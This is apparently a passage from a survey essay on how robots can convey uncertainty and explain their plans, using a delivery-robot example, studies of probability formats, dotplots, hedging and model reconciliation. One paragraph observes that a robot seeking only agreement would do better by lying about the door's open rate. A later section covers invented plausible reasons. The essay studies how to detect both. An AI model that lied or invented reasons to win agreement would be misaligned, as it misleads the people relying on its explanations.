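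Words alone can also make a risk sound bigger than it is. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared descriptions of side effects in words alone with descriptions in words and numbers. Readers who got only words gave higher and less accurate estimates, and the difference was largest for rare side effects. "There's a small risk of a long delay" could therefore make the delivery robot's 6% chance of a 10.5-minute trip sound much worse than it is.

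A published scale can define which probabilities a speaker means by a word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scale helps only listeners who know it, so it won't help most people who pass a robot in a corridor.

Fixed categories can also hide the reason for a decision. The IPCC's definition of "likely" covers both 70% and 85%, but the delivery robot stops to look when the door has a 70% chance of being open and drives straight on at 85%. If a robot uses such words, it should switch words at the probability where its decision changes, and also state the probability as a number.

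### Percentages or frequencies

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people handle "70%" or "70 in 100" better. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments gave participants different tasks.

Frequencies help most in problems that call for Bayes' rule. Suppose a technician wants to know how likely it is that the door is open when the delivery robot's camera shows it as open. In percentages, the problem reads: "The door is open 70% of the time. The camera shows an open door as open 90% of the time and a shut door as open 20% of the time." The technician has to do two multiplications, an addition and a division. In frequencies, it reads: "Out of 100 visits, the door is open on 70, and the camera shows it as open on 63 of them. It is shut on the other 30, and the camera shows it as open on 6 of those." The multiplications are already done, so the technician only has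 to add 63 and 6 and divide 63 by the total, 69, to get 91%.

In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues summarise Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's classic finding that laypeople follow Bayes' rule more often when probabilities are given as frequencies. Two later studies in *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* also found that frequencies helped, though most people still got the answer wrong. When the data matched people's experience, 39% solved the problem with frequencies and 14% with probabilities. When the data did not match, the figures were only 9% and 2%.

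*Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* found no benefit, with about 14.5% of participants solving an internet security problem in either format. But the question asked for "the likelihood" without saying that the answer should be a number, and answers such as "very likely" counted as wrong, so the test may have missed a real difference. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* also cites evidence that people do much worse when asked for the probability of a single event than when asked for a count within a group.

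People answered correctly more often with percentages than with frequencies out of 100 in a task that didn't require Bayes' rule. For *Formats for improving risk communication in medical tradeoff decisions* (2006), Waters and colleagues asked 2,601 people whether a hypothetical treatment that would lower one risk and raise another would increase or decrease the total risk.

The delivery robot has a similar trade-off to explain. If it drives straight on, it meets a shut door on 30% of trips. If it looks first, it meets one on 6% and makes a needless detour on another 7%. A listener can quickly compare 30% with 6% plus 7%. Written as "30 in 100", each figure needs a second number. *Key Messages for Presenting Quantitative Information about Decision Outcomes* suggests that people may compare percentages more easily because there are fewer numbers to process. It also finds no apparent benefit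 in giving both formats together.

These experiments also use the word "frequency" for two different things. One is a percentage restated as a count, such as "six in 100." The other is a set of nested counts, as in the camera example, where the 63 visits are part of the 70 and the 70 are part of the 100. This nesting is what makes the Bayesian problem easier.

Robots can usually spare people that problem by giving them the answer, such as "When my camera shows the door as open, it is open about nine times in ten." The nested counts are useful for someone who asks how the robot calculated it. Percentages are better for comparing two plans.

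Both formats need a *reference class*, the set of cases the number describes. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify one. "There's a 19% chance of a delay" has the same fault, since it could refer to trips, days or deliveries. "About 19% of my trips to this office take more than six minutes" is clearer.

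Some probabilities aren't based on counted cases. When Stein's robot gives a classroom a 60% chance of leading to the goal, the figure is the output of a neural network. "Six in ten classrooms like this one lead to the goal" would be easier to picture, but it would wrongly imply that the robot has a record of how often such classrooms do.

### Ranges and trust

If a robot has only ten trips to go on, it can give a range with its estimate. Designers may worry that this will cost it people's trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested that worry with official statistics, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and some also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These are their average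 ratings on seven-point scales:

| | Number alone | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust, while the caveat lowered trust in both the number and the writers. When van der Bles and colleagues combined the four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number, but only by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the caveat, and the range had practically no effect on trust in the source. Among 1,531 readers on the BBC website, those who saw unemployment given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who saw 3.9% alone.

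In the third experiment, giving a range after the estimate did not significantly lower trust in the number, but replacing the estimate with a range did, as did using the form "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, even on how uncertain people thought the number was. A robot that says "I estimate four minutes" may therefore not convey any uncertainty to its listener.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 figures. Their first study had 10,519 participants in 12 countries, and their second, with 2,309 people in the UK, included projections as well as current figures. They point out that the verbal caveat was also vague, because it didn't indicate how far off the number might be. That vagueness may have caused the loss of trust, in which case a robot should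 say how far off its estimate could be.

Kerr and colleagues, however, cite a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range instead of one number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

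A robot that gives a range with its estimate aims to keep people's trust, but also to have them rely less on an estimate from ten trips than on one from 1,000. The range may not have this second effect. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the range hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed to people. The researchers suggest that, without further context, people could not tell whether a range was wide. The robot can supply this context by saying whether any value in the range would change its choice.

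A robot also has to choose which range to give. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that ranges for an unknown average can mislead people more than ranges for single outcomes. For example, after the delivery robot has made ten trips, the average time for looking first could be from 3.5 to 4.9 minutes. Anyone who hears "between 3.5 and 4.9 minutes" will expect the robot to arrive in that time, but every trip in its model takes either 1.5 minutes or at least 5.5.

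### Icons, dots and animations

An *icon array* is a grid of small symbols, one per case, with colour or shape marking the cases where the event happens. In *Too Worried to Judge*, people found medical probabilities easier to understand as icons than as written frequencies. The experiment used two scenarios with different probabilities, and only people who saw icons gave ratings that reflected the difference. Waters and colleagues found that people judged total risk more accurately with a graphical display than with text alone.

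Icon arrays suit events that either happen or don't. For quantities such as travel times, Kay and colleagues introduced the *quantile dotplot*, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability, or 5% if there are 20 dots. The dots pile up over the most likely times. A reader can find the chance of a late bus by counting dots instead of judging an area under a curve.

Kay and colleagues found that people estimated probabilities slightly more precisely from a dotplot of few outcomes than from a smooth density curve. The variance of their estimates was about 1.15 times lower with the dotplot, which made them 1 to 3 percentage points more precise. Participants found the curves more attractive.

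In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), participants used a simulated phone app to choose when to go to a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent at home and at their destination, lost coins while waiting at the stop, and had to wait for another bus if they missed the first. With a 50-dot quantile dotplot, their expected earnings were 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted arrival time. They did nearly as well with a cumulative probability curve, and better with either display than with text.

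Wu, Guo and colleagues, including Jessica Hullman, one of the original researchers, later re-analysed the data in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023). They calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the payment scheme. Reading the display perfectly would have added less than 30 cents to that person's pay over the whole experiment, so participants had little reason to study it.

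In the new analysis, text came first under all three payment schemes, and the 50-dot plot came fourth out of ten under two of them and eighth under the third. Wu and colleagues averaged over all trials, while the original ranking used only the last trial. They also could not reproduce the original payoffs exactly. The advantage of dotplots over text is therefore uncertain.

A robot that speaks can use a sentence such as "I get there within six minutes on 81% of trips", which may work as well as a picture. The robot still has to choose which probability to state, because a text display with a 60% probability did best under two of the payment schemes and one with 85% did best under the third. To choose, it needs information about how bad a late arrival would be.

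People also don't always decide well with the display they read best. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), participants saw a fantasy sports team's predicted scores with and without a new player. They estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay for him. Dotplots led to the least biased estimates, but other displays led to the least biased decisions. In their re-analysis, Wu and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose partly from the estimation question, because the decision depended more directly on the chance of winning.

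Most of Kale and colleagues' participants reported judging by the distance between the two distributions, regardless of each one's spread. Marking the averages made decisions worse in most cases, but a robot's planner compares averages, so a faithful explanation has to include them. The delivery robot could mark the averages when it explains its choice and leave them out when it gives someone an estimated arrival time for a parcel.

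Hullman and colleagues developed the *hypothetical outcome plot*, an animation that shows one possible outcome in each frame. According to Kay and colleagues, people estimated some probabilities more accurately from these animations than from error bars or violin plots, which draw a distribution as a shape of varying width. But getting a precise answer takes longer, because people have to watch more frames. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues, the animations showed 20 outcomes in eight seconds. Wu and colleagues re-analysed the estimates from that experiment and found that people had got the least information from the animations and the most from the dotplots, perhaps because they stopped watching the animations too soon.

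Animation could still help robots show their routes. Playing a few simulated journeys one after another would let people see each journey in full, unlike the overlaid maps by Yau and colleagues.

### One delivery in three forms

Before it sets out, the delivery robot could describe its trip with a range: "I'll take between one and a half and ten and a half minutes." It could also count outcomes: "Out of 20 trips like this, ten take a minute and a half, six take five and a half, three take six and a half, and one takes ten and a half." Or it could send a dotplot to the phone of the person waiting, turned on its side here:

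| Minutes | Each dot is 1 trip in 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 5.5 | ● ● ● ● ● ● |
| 6.5 | ● ● ● |
| 10.5 | ● |

The range is correct but nearly useless. A listener who takes its middle as the best guess will expect the robot in six minutes, although half the trips take a quarter of that time. The spoken counts contain the same information as the dotplot, but few people could remember them all. With the dotplot, someone who has to leave in six minutes can count 16 of the 20 dots within that time and estimate an 80% chance that the robot will arrive before then, which is close to the true 81.4%.

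The dotplot is the best of the three for a person with a phone. Someone standing next to the robot needs a shorter sentence, such as "Half the time I'm there in a minute and a half, but one trip in five takes more than six minutes."

The dotplot shows no dot for an outcome at the far end with a probability below 2.5%, so a 1% chance of a half-hour breakdown would not change the picture. The robot would have to mention that chance separately.

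The plot also doesn't show how much evidence the robot's estimate of the odds is based on. With 200 crowded trips in 1,000, the robot estimates the crowd rate at 20% and draws the plot above. With two crowded trips in ten, a hundredth of the evidence, it estimates 25%, and only one dot moves, from 1.5 minutes to 5.5. *Presenting Probabilities*, a guide for patient decision aids, describes separate ways to show randomness and uncertainty about the odds, but says that evidence on how they affect people is limited. Until there is more, a line under the plot, such as "based on ten trips", would at least tell people how much evidence the robot has.

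Once the camera shows the door as open, the robot should redraw the plot, with 15 dots at 1.5 minutes, three at 6.5 and two at 10.5. It could also colour the dots by cause, to separate the three trips with crowds from the two where the camera was wrong about the door.

### Displays, hedges and gestures on robots

The findings on nested frequencies, stated ranges, icon arrays and dotplots come from other fields. Experiments on robots have tested a narrower set of formats, including the confidence figures in Wang and colleagues' scouting missions and the success percentages in Cruz and colleagues' survey. The findings from other fields may not carry over to robots unchanged. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* describes a study by Schömbs and colleagues in which people made decisions with a robot's help, and both the form of the display and its embodiment influenced their judgements.

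Kay and colleagues describe a weather experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which participants decided whether to salt the roads against ice. Those who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who were told only which choice was best. Kay and colleagues argue that people may stop trusting advice that is right on average, because it sometimes leads to precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

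A study with robots suggests giving people both descriptive guidance, which shows the information needed for a decision, such as probabilities, and prescriptive guidance, which shows the recommended actions. Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, summarises the system, MARS, which he developed with Luebbers and Hayes. MARS uses augmented reality, which draws graphics over a person's view of the real surroundings. The person and the robot share a map that gives each place a probability of being one of their goals, and the descriptive guidance can show these probabilities.

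Participants tried the two kinds of guidance, separately and together, in a three-dimensional game of Minesweeper with a robot. The combination improved trust, interpretability and performance, and made people more independent. Tabrez gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the second kind of guidance added.

Participants were frustrated when recommended paths suddenly changed, and they interpreted the changes as a lack of confidence. The delivery robot could cause the same reaction. If it projected an arrow towards the short corridor before checking the door, it would have to redirect the arrow on 31% of trips. It could instead draw both routes from the start and label them "if the door is open" and "if it's shut", so that a change of route looks like part of the plan.

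Kay and colleagues note that people read opacity less accurately than height, width or area. Bars of different heights may therefore be easier to compare than parts of the floor shaded by their probability, at least when there are only a few places to show.

Spoken hedges such as "I think" need no display. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging by an AI partner without a robot body. The AI placed puzzle pieces according to another player's instructions. The 210 participants saw the conversation so far and one reply by the AI, then rated how likely the reply was to be correct and how confident the AI seemed:

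| What participants saw | Rated chance of being correct (out of 100) | Rated confidence of the AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reply | 77.6 | 85.5 |
| Described reply | 67.3 | 85.7 |
| Hedged reply | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Visible board | 53.7 | 83.3 |
| Reply for which the AI chose whether to hedge | 61.5 | 56.6 |

The AI placed only 36% of pieces correctly in these puzzles, so people who saw the generic reply trusted it far too much. Hedging reduced this misplaced trust. Showing people the board reduced it just as much, even though the AI seemed about as confident as before. A robot that can show people what it has done, or what its camera sees, may therefore need to talk less about its doubts.

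The last row shows that hedging as often as the AI is wrong doesn't help unless the hedges coincide with its errors. In that condition, the AI hedged when its belief was spread over many possibilities. The researchers set the threshold so that it hedged on 51% of turns, close to its error rate of 52%, but the spread of its belief was only a weak sign of error. Many of the hedges therefore came on turns when the AI was right, yet people still saw it as much less confident. People responded similarly to the random confidence reports in Conlon and colleagues' experiment.

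Robots can also express doubt through movement. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) cites work by Hough and Schlangen, who found that observers judged a simple robot's uncertainty more reliably when its designers built signs of uncertainty into its movements. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* describes a robot arm that hesitated when it and a person reached for the same object, using a pattern taken from human reaching. In another study, a robot gave nonverbal warnings before it performed badly, which improved the interaction and helped people form more suitable expectations.

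Movement is quick to read and works across languages, but it carries little detail. Most of these methods signal only whether the robot is unsure, a single probability, or a coming failure. A pause in front of a door doesn't show whether the robot estimates a 70% or a 50% chance that the door is open. The delivery robot could turn its camera towards the door while it waits, to show what it is unsure about, and then say how unsure it is.

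## Fitting the explanation to what the listener already believes

Suppose a caretaker thinks the corridor door is open 95% of the time. If that were right, driving straight to the short corridor would take the delivery robot an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4 minutes. Stopping to look first would add half a minute, for a total of 2.9, without changing the route. Even if the camera showed a shut door, the caretaker would still give a 70% chance that it was open, and the short corridor is the better choice above 62.5%. The stop therefore seems like a waste of time to the caretaker. The robot can correct the caretaker's estimate by saying, "That door is shut three times in ten."

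*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a correction of this kind. It assumes that a plan puzzles a listener when it isn't the best plan in the listener's own model of the task. *Model reconciliation* means finding the smallest change to the listener's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too.

### The smallest correction

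The original method is for classical planning, which has no probabilities. The robot's model M_R is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. M_H is the listener's version of that list. If C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan there, the robot's best plan π* needs explaining when

C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

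An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, each of which brings it into line with M_R. It is *complete* if, in the corrected model M′,

C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

and *minimally complete* if no smaller set of changes achieves this. In words, the listener hears just enough to agree that no other plan would be cheaper.

One example uses the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. To someone who doesn't know this, the arm movement looks pointless, and "I have to tuck in my arm before I move" is enough to explain it. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be down, and doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will puzzle them again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a *monotonic* explanation, which no further correction can undo. Here, the robot would explain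 both that tucking in the arm lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

In tests where the two models differed in ten places, the minimally complete explanations contained one to three corrections and the monotonic ones one to five. On one problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

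The smallest correction isn't always unique. Suppose another listener thinks that the door is open 80% of the time and that a trip that meets a shut door takes 8.5 minutes instead of 10. Correcting either number would make looking first the best plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value theoretically equivalent corrections differently, so counting corrections isn't enough to choose between them.

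The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the listener expects. For the caretaker, it would drive straight on, which adds an average of half a minute to each trip.

### When the mistake is a probability

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to MDPs. The listener's model can now differ from the robot's in its transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor or the odds of each starting state. A correction replaces one of the listener's numbers with the robot's. A listener like the caretaker may therefore know every fact about the corridors, the door and the camera and still find the plan puzzling because they have a rate wrong.

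Listeners can also partly accept a rate, which is harder to do with a fact. Looking first is the best plan for any belief between 41% and 81%, so the caretaker doesn't have to accept exactly 70%. But a caretaker who trusts the robot no more than their own experience might settle halfway, at 82.5%, and the stop would still look slightly wasteful. Sakai and Nagai note that people don't easily give up strongly held beliefs, and that they must fully trust whoever is correcting them. "I've found it shut on 30 of my last 100 visits" gives the caretaker a better reason to change their estimate than the rate alone. It also invites a useful reply, for instance that someone has propped the door open since Monday.

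A robot built only to win agreement would do better by lying. If it claimed the door was open half the time, the halfway point would be 72.5%, and the caretaker would accept the stop. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the messages to be true, and they call the similarity between generating explanations and generating lies troubling. Chakraborti and colleagues rule out these lies by allowing only corrections that agree with the robot's model.

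With random outcomes, explaining a policy is different from explaining a single trip. Sreedharan and colleagues count a policy as explained when it is optimal in the corrected model, including its choices in situations that hardly ever arise. A trip τ that someone has watched is explained when some optimal policy π in the corrected model gives

P(τ | π) > δ

where δ is a small threshold, because unlikely events surprise people even when they know that such events can happen. Some trips stay unexplained whatever the robot says. With δ at 10%, no correction could explain the delivery robot's 10.5-minute trip, which happens 6% of the time, so the robot has to describe it as bad luck.

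A threshold on the probability of a whole trip is also unfair to long trips. If a robot crosses 20 cells with a 25% chance of slipping in each, it has a 0.3% chance of never slipping, even though that is the most likely single sequence of events. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by judging each step separately.

Correcting the listener's model is enough only if the listener can then work out the best plan. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that people plan as well as the robot does. But a caretaker who accepts that the door is open 70% of the time still has to calculate that looking first takes 3.9 minutes on average and driving straight on takes 4.4, and few people could do that in their heads. The robot should therefore add the comparison: "That door is shut three times in ten, and when it is, I lose about eight minutes, so a quick look saves time."

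### Learning what people find puzzling

A robot rarely has a copy of the listener's model, so Sreedharan and colleagues train a program to predict whether a given step will seem odd to a person who has heard certain messages. The robot then picks the set of messages with the lowest total penalty, counting a penalty for giving the messages and one for each step that would still seem odd.

The researchers tested this with 45 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched a simulated warehouse robot with a full battery carry a fragile box to an inspection station. Participants knew the station only as the place where the robot recharges, so the detour looked unnecessary. They marked each step as explainable or not, and received seven messages one at a time in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd in the first run.

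A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers scored 0.935 in cross-validation. It predicted that "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough on its own, because people would infer that the box was fragile. A robot can therefore sometimes leave out a message that the strict definition requires, in this case a second one saying that the box is fragile.

The study provides little evidence about correcting a listener's beliefs about probabilities. The only random event was a slip, which had a 25% chance of happening on some cells and tilted the picture of the robot without delaying it. The tree predicted that people would accept slips without explanation. They might have reacted differently if slips had delayed the robot.

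### Different types of listener

The same predictions will not work for everyone when people hold different mistaken beliefs. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, assume that listeners fall into a few types, each with its own model of the task. Their program finds these types from many observers' answers about whether they would expect a step after hearing certain messages. It groups observers who need similar messages, and stops adding groups when another would do little to reduce disagreement within them.

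When the robot meets someone new, it doesn't know their type, so Soni and colleagues treat the conversation as a POMDP. The listener's type is the hidden part of the state. The actions are the possible messages and a special action that shows the next step of the robot's behaviour. The observations are the listener's labels, "expected" or "unexpected", and the robot pays a cost for each message and each unexpected step. After every reply, it updates its belief b(t) that the listener is of type t:

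b′(t) ∝ b(t) × Π P(lᵢ | step i, messages given, t)

The product runs over the labels lᵢ for all the steps shown so far.

For example, suppose half the people in the delivery robot's building think the door is almost always open, and 90% of them would call the stop unexpected. The other half know the door is often shut, and only 20% of them would call the stop unexpected. If a person calls the stop unexpected, the probability that they belong to the first group rises from 50% to 82%. The robot can learn this only if it stays silent at first, so staying silent can be an information-gathering action, like looking at the door.

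The update can make the robot overconfident because, at every new step, it counts the labels for all earlier steps again as if they were new evidence. In the user study, the program kept earlier labels unless people changed them. Counting the same "unexpected" label three times would raise the 82% to 99%.

Soni and colleagues first tested the method on simulated listeners. One test was a rescue task with five types of listener, where each message and each unexpected step lost the robot one point. Two of their three planners scored 0.93 points below a robot that knew the listener's type. The third, which uses a rougher estimate to reduce computation, scored 5.86 points below that robot, and a robot that treated everyone as the same type scored 12.06 points below it. Only one of the two best planners looked ahead to discover the type, and this helped little, probably because a wrong guess tends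 to lead to an unexpected label that corrects it.

They then ran a study with 40 people. Each person learned a description of the rescue task that contained one type's mistakes. One type, for example, believed that refuelling was unnecessary and that puddles could break the robot. Half of the participants received messages that the robot chose for them as it inferred their type. The other half received *conformant* explanations, which are meant to make the plan understandable to every type at once.

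| | Conformant | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the robot | 120 s | 101 s |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz on the corrected facts (out of 4) | 2.60 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The second row is the most interesting because the conformant messages were supposed to cover everyone's mistakes. People probably missed or forgot the corrections they needed among those meant for others, which is a practical argument against giving everyone every correction.

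The study's conditions favoured personalisation, though, because the researchers had given participants their false beliefs only minutes earlier, and the robot had learned about exactly those five types from simulated observers. Real listeners have mistaken beliefs that no one has listed, and they hold them more firmly. The mistakes in the study also concerned which actions were worthwhile or harmful, so no participant had to revise a probability.

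### Disagreements about what matters

Sometimes the listener agrees with the robot about the facts and the odds but has different priorities. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) infers those priorities from a single action the user would have preferred. Suggesting one action is less work for the user than drawing a whole alternative path.

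Their reward is a sum of named penalties, each multiplied by a weight. The program looks for weights φ′ as close as possible to the planner's weights φ, under which the user's action would be at least as good as the planner's:

minimise Σ |φ′ᵢ − φᵢ| subject to Q(b, user's action) ≥ Q(b, planner's action)

It calculates both action values for the current belief b with the new weights, using an online planner that searches a tree of possible futures.

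In the example, a dispatcher has two repairers and three sites with suspected faults. The penalty for a fault that lasts too long is 250 points at the first site and 125 at each of the others. The planner sends both repairers to the first site, and the user asks why one doesn't go to the second. The program reduces the weight of the first site's penalty from 1 to 0.68 and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The suggested explanation is that the user seems to give the first site's penalty only 70% of the importance that the planner gives it.

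This is a stronger claim than the calculation supports. The program returns the nearest weights that would justify the user's choice, and a user who cares much less about the first site could make the same choice. "At most about 70%" would be safer. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many different weights could justify the same action and that the estimate is poor when the user's priorities are far from the planner's. They offer the example as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

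The method also assumes that any disagreement is about priorities. In the example, a repair can fail, which is one reason to send two people. A user who thinks repairs always work might object to the second visit while sharing every priority. The delivery robot would misread its caretaker in the same way. If the robot assumed the caretaker accepted its 70%, the smallest change of weights that justifies driving straight on would reduce the importance of delays at a shut door to 77%. The robot would then say, "You seem to mind shut doors less than I do", when the caretaker minds them just as much but thinks they are rare. Asking "How often do you think it's shut?" would show whether they disagree about priorities or about how often the door is shut.

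*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes) similarly assumes that a human teammate who plays badly is reasoning well but doesn't know part of the reward function. The robot works out how a person would act without knowing each part, compares this with the person's moves, and names the missing part that would help most. With ten parts, there are 1,024 possible combinations of known and unknown parts to compare.

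### When to explain

Tabrez and colleagues tested their system on a colour version of Sudoku that people played with a real robot arm. When the robot predicted a failure, it warned the person after they had picked a colour but before they placed it, while they could still change the move. The robot uses the POMDP to weigh the value of a correction against the progress it could make on the task instead.

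Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, give a rule for the timing. Drones search a maze for treasure and recommend a path to a human player, and the recommendation can change abruptly after a new sensor reading. Explaining every recommendation would annoy people and teach them to stop listening. The robot therefore compares what it recommends with what it thinks the player expects, using two measures:

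- D is the difference between the reward the robot expects from its recommended path and the reward the player expects from their own.
- T measures the difference between the two paths, by adding up the cells that lie on only one of them and giving more weight to cells near the player.

The value of an explanation is the largest of αD, βT and a weighted sum of both. The robot explains when this value exceeds the penalty for interrupting. Designers have to tune the weights and the penalty for each task.

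For the delivery robot and its caretaker, D would be 3.9 − 2.4 = 1.5 minutes, which may well justify a sentence of explanation. But T would be zero, because a robot that stops doesn't enter any new cells. A rule that used only paths would keep the robot silent when it stops, which is the behaviour that puzzles people, so for this purpose the measure should also count the time spent in each cell.

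To check the rule, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction videos of three games in which the justifications came at different times. The students had no task of their own to do while watching, so their opinions are weak evidence about what helps a player. The larger online study compared kinds of justification but didn't test when to give them.

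The right moment may also depend on the person. *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, a workshop paper by Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, proposes a POMDP whose hidden state includes the user's trust in the robot and ability to do the task alone. The robot would infer both from whether the user accepts its suggestions and how well the user does. It would then decide whether to help, whether to explain and which kind of explanation to use, with a larger penalty for options that take more mental effort.

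Natarajan and colleagues had collected data for the adaptive robot but had not yet trained or tested it when they reported their work. In the data collection study, 36 people played the code-breaking game Mastermind with suggestions from an imperfect robot. Explanations of which features mattered most made people who played well alone less likely to accept bad suggestions or reject good ones. Weaker players became less likely to reject good suggestions, but not less likely to accept bad ones. These patterns are preliminary, because dividing 36 people evenly among three kinds of explanation and two levels of ability would leave about six in each group.

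### When the robot misjudges its listener

All these methods depend on an estimate of what the listener believes, which may be less accurate than the robot's estimate of the door. If the estimate of the listener is wrong, the robot may correct mistakes the listener never made and miss real ones. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model, because users would have to describe everything they believe about the task. Luebbers and colleagues' drones assume that players still expect whatever the last recommendation implied, which is wrong for anyone who ignored it.

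A robot can learn what the listener believes during the conversation. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot offers an explanation, the person responds, and the robot uses the response to refine its estimate of the person's model before it tries again. The method represents the robot's and the person's models as logic programs, without probabilities. The 2026 work on assistive robots uses a language model to predict, from the user's question and the robot's own records, where the user's view differs from the robot's. No one has to write down the user's model, but the prediction is still a guess, and the robot should take the facts for its correction from its own records.

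Another reply is that a rough estimate is often good enough. Suppose an unnecessary sentence takes up three seconds of a listener's attention, while omitting a necessary one leaves them puzzled for the whole 30-second stop. The robot should then say that the door is often shut whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the listener needs to hear it. It can be badly wrong about that chance and still make the right choice. This works for one short sentence, but with ten possible corrections the robot would again be giving the long conformant explanations that served Soni and colleagues' participants less well.

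Studies with people provide the least evidence about correcting wrong probabilities. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), studies with map pictures found that people understood model reconciliation explanations and considered them necessary, but those studies used classical planning. As of October 2026, apparently no experiment has had a robot correct people's wrong estimate of a probability and then measured whether the robot's behaviour made sense to them. Such an experiment would need to ask participants for their estimates before and after the correction, because someone whose estimate falls from 95% to 82.5% has learned something but would still tell the robot to drive on.

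## Checking that a simple explanation still matches the planning

A listener can accept an explanation, find the robot's behaviour sensible and still have heard the wrong reason. Simple explanations go wrong in three ways, all of which could happen to the delivery robot:

- The explanation leaves out something decisive. "The short way takes one minute and the long way takes five" is true of a clear run, but it omits the chance of a shut door, without which the robot would never stop to look.
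- It contains a wrong number. After its camera shows the door as open, the robot might say, "My camera misses one shut door in five, so there's a 20% chance that this one is shut." The correct figure is 9%, because the door is usually open to begin with.
- It gives a plausible reason that the planner never used. "I stopped to let people pass" sounds considerate, but in the robot's model, stopping has no effect on crowds.

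A bystander is unlikely to notice an invented reason, because a convincing one fits everything they can see. A program with access to the planner has a better chance, but no single test finds all three faults.

### Changing the stated reason and planning again

If the robot acted for the reason it gives, removing that reason should change what it does. A program can therefore delete the reason from the planning model, work out the best plan again and compare the two actions:

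| Stated reason for stopping | Change to the model | Best plan afterwards | Still stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I stopped to let people pass" | No crowds | Look first (3.3 min, against 3.7 for driving straight on) | yes |
| "The door might be shut" | Door always open | Drive straight on (2.0 min, against 2.5 for looking first) | no |
| "I needed a look at the door" | Camera switched off | Drive straight on (4.4 min, against 4.9 with the stop) | no |

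The first reason fails because the robot would stop even in an empty building.

To find a decisive omission, the program instead keeps only what the explanation mentions. The explanation "The short way is usually quicker, but a shut door would delay me a lot, so a quick look is worth it" leaves out the crowds. The robot still looks first in a model without crowds, so they aren't needed to explain the stop. The explanation "The short way takes one minute and the long way takes five" doesn't mention that the door might be shut. It fails because the robot would drive straight on in a model where the door is open.

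A change in the robot's behavior supports an explanation only if it affects the decision being explained. If crowds appeared more than 55% of the time, the robot would take the long corridor. This shows that crowds can affect its route, but not that they are its reason for stopping.

The test can also reject a true reason when the robot has two, each enough to justify its choice. Suppose the robot knows that the door is shut and that the short corridor is crowded nine times in ten. With the shut door alone, the short corridor would take 10 minutes, and with the crowds alone it would average 5.5 minutes. The long corridor remains the better choice when either reason is removed alone, so neither seems to matter. The choice changes only when the program removes both at once, and with ten possible reasons there are 1,023 combinations to try.

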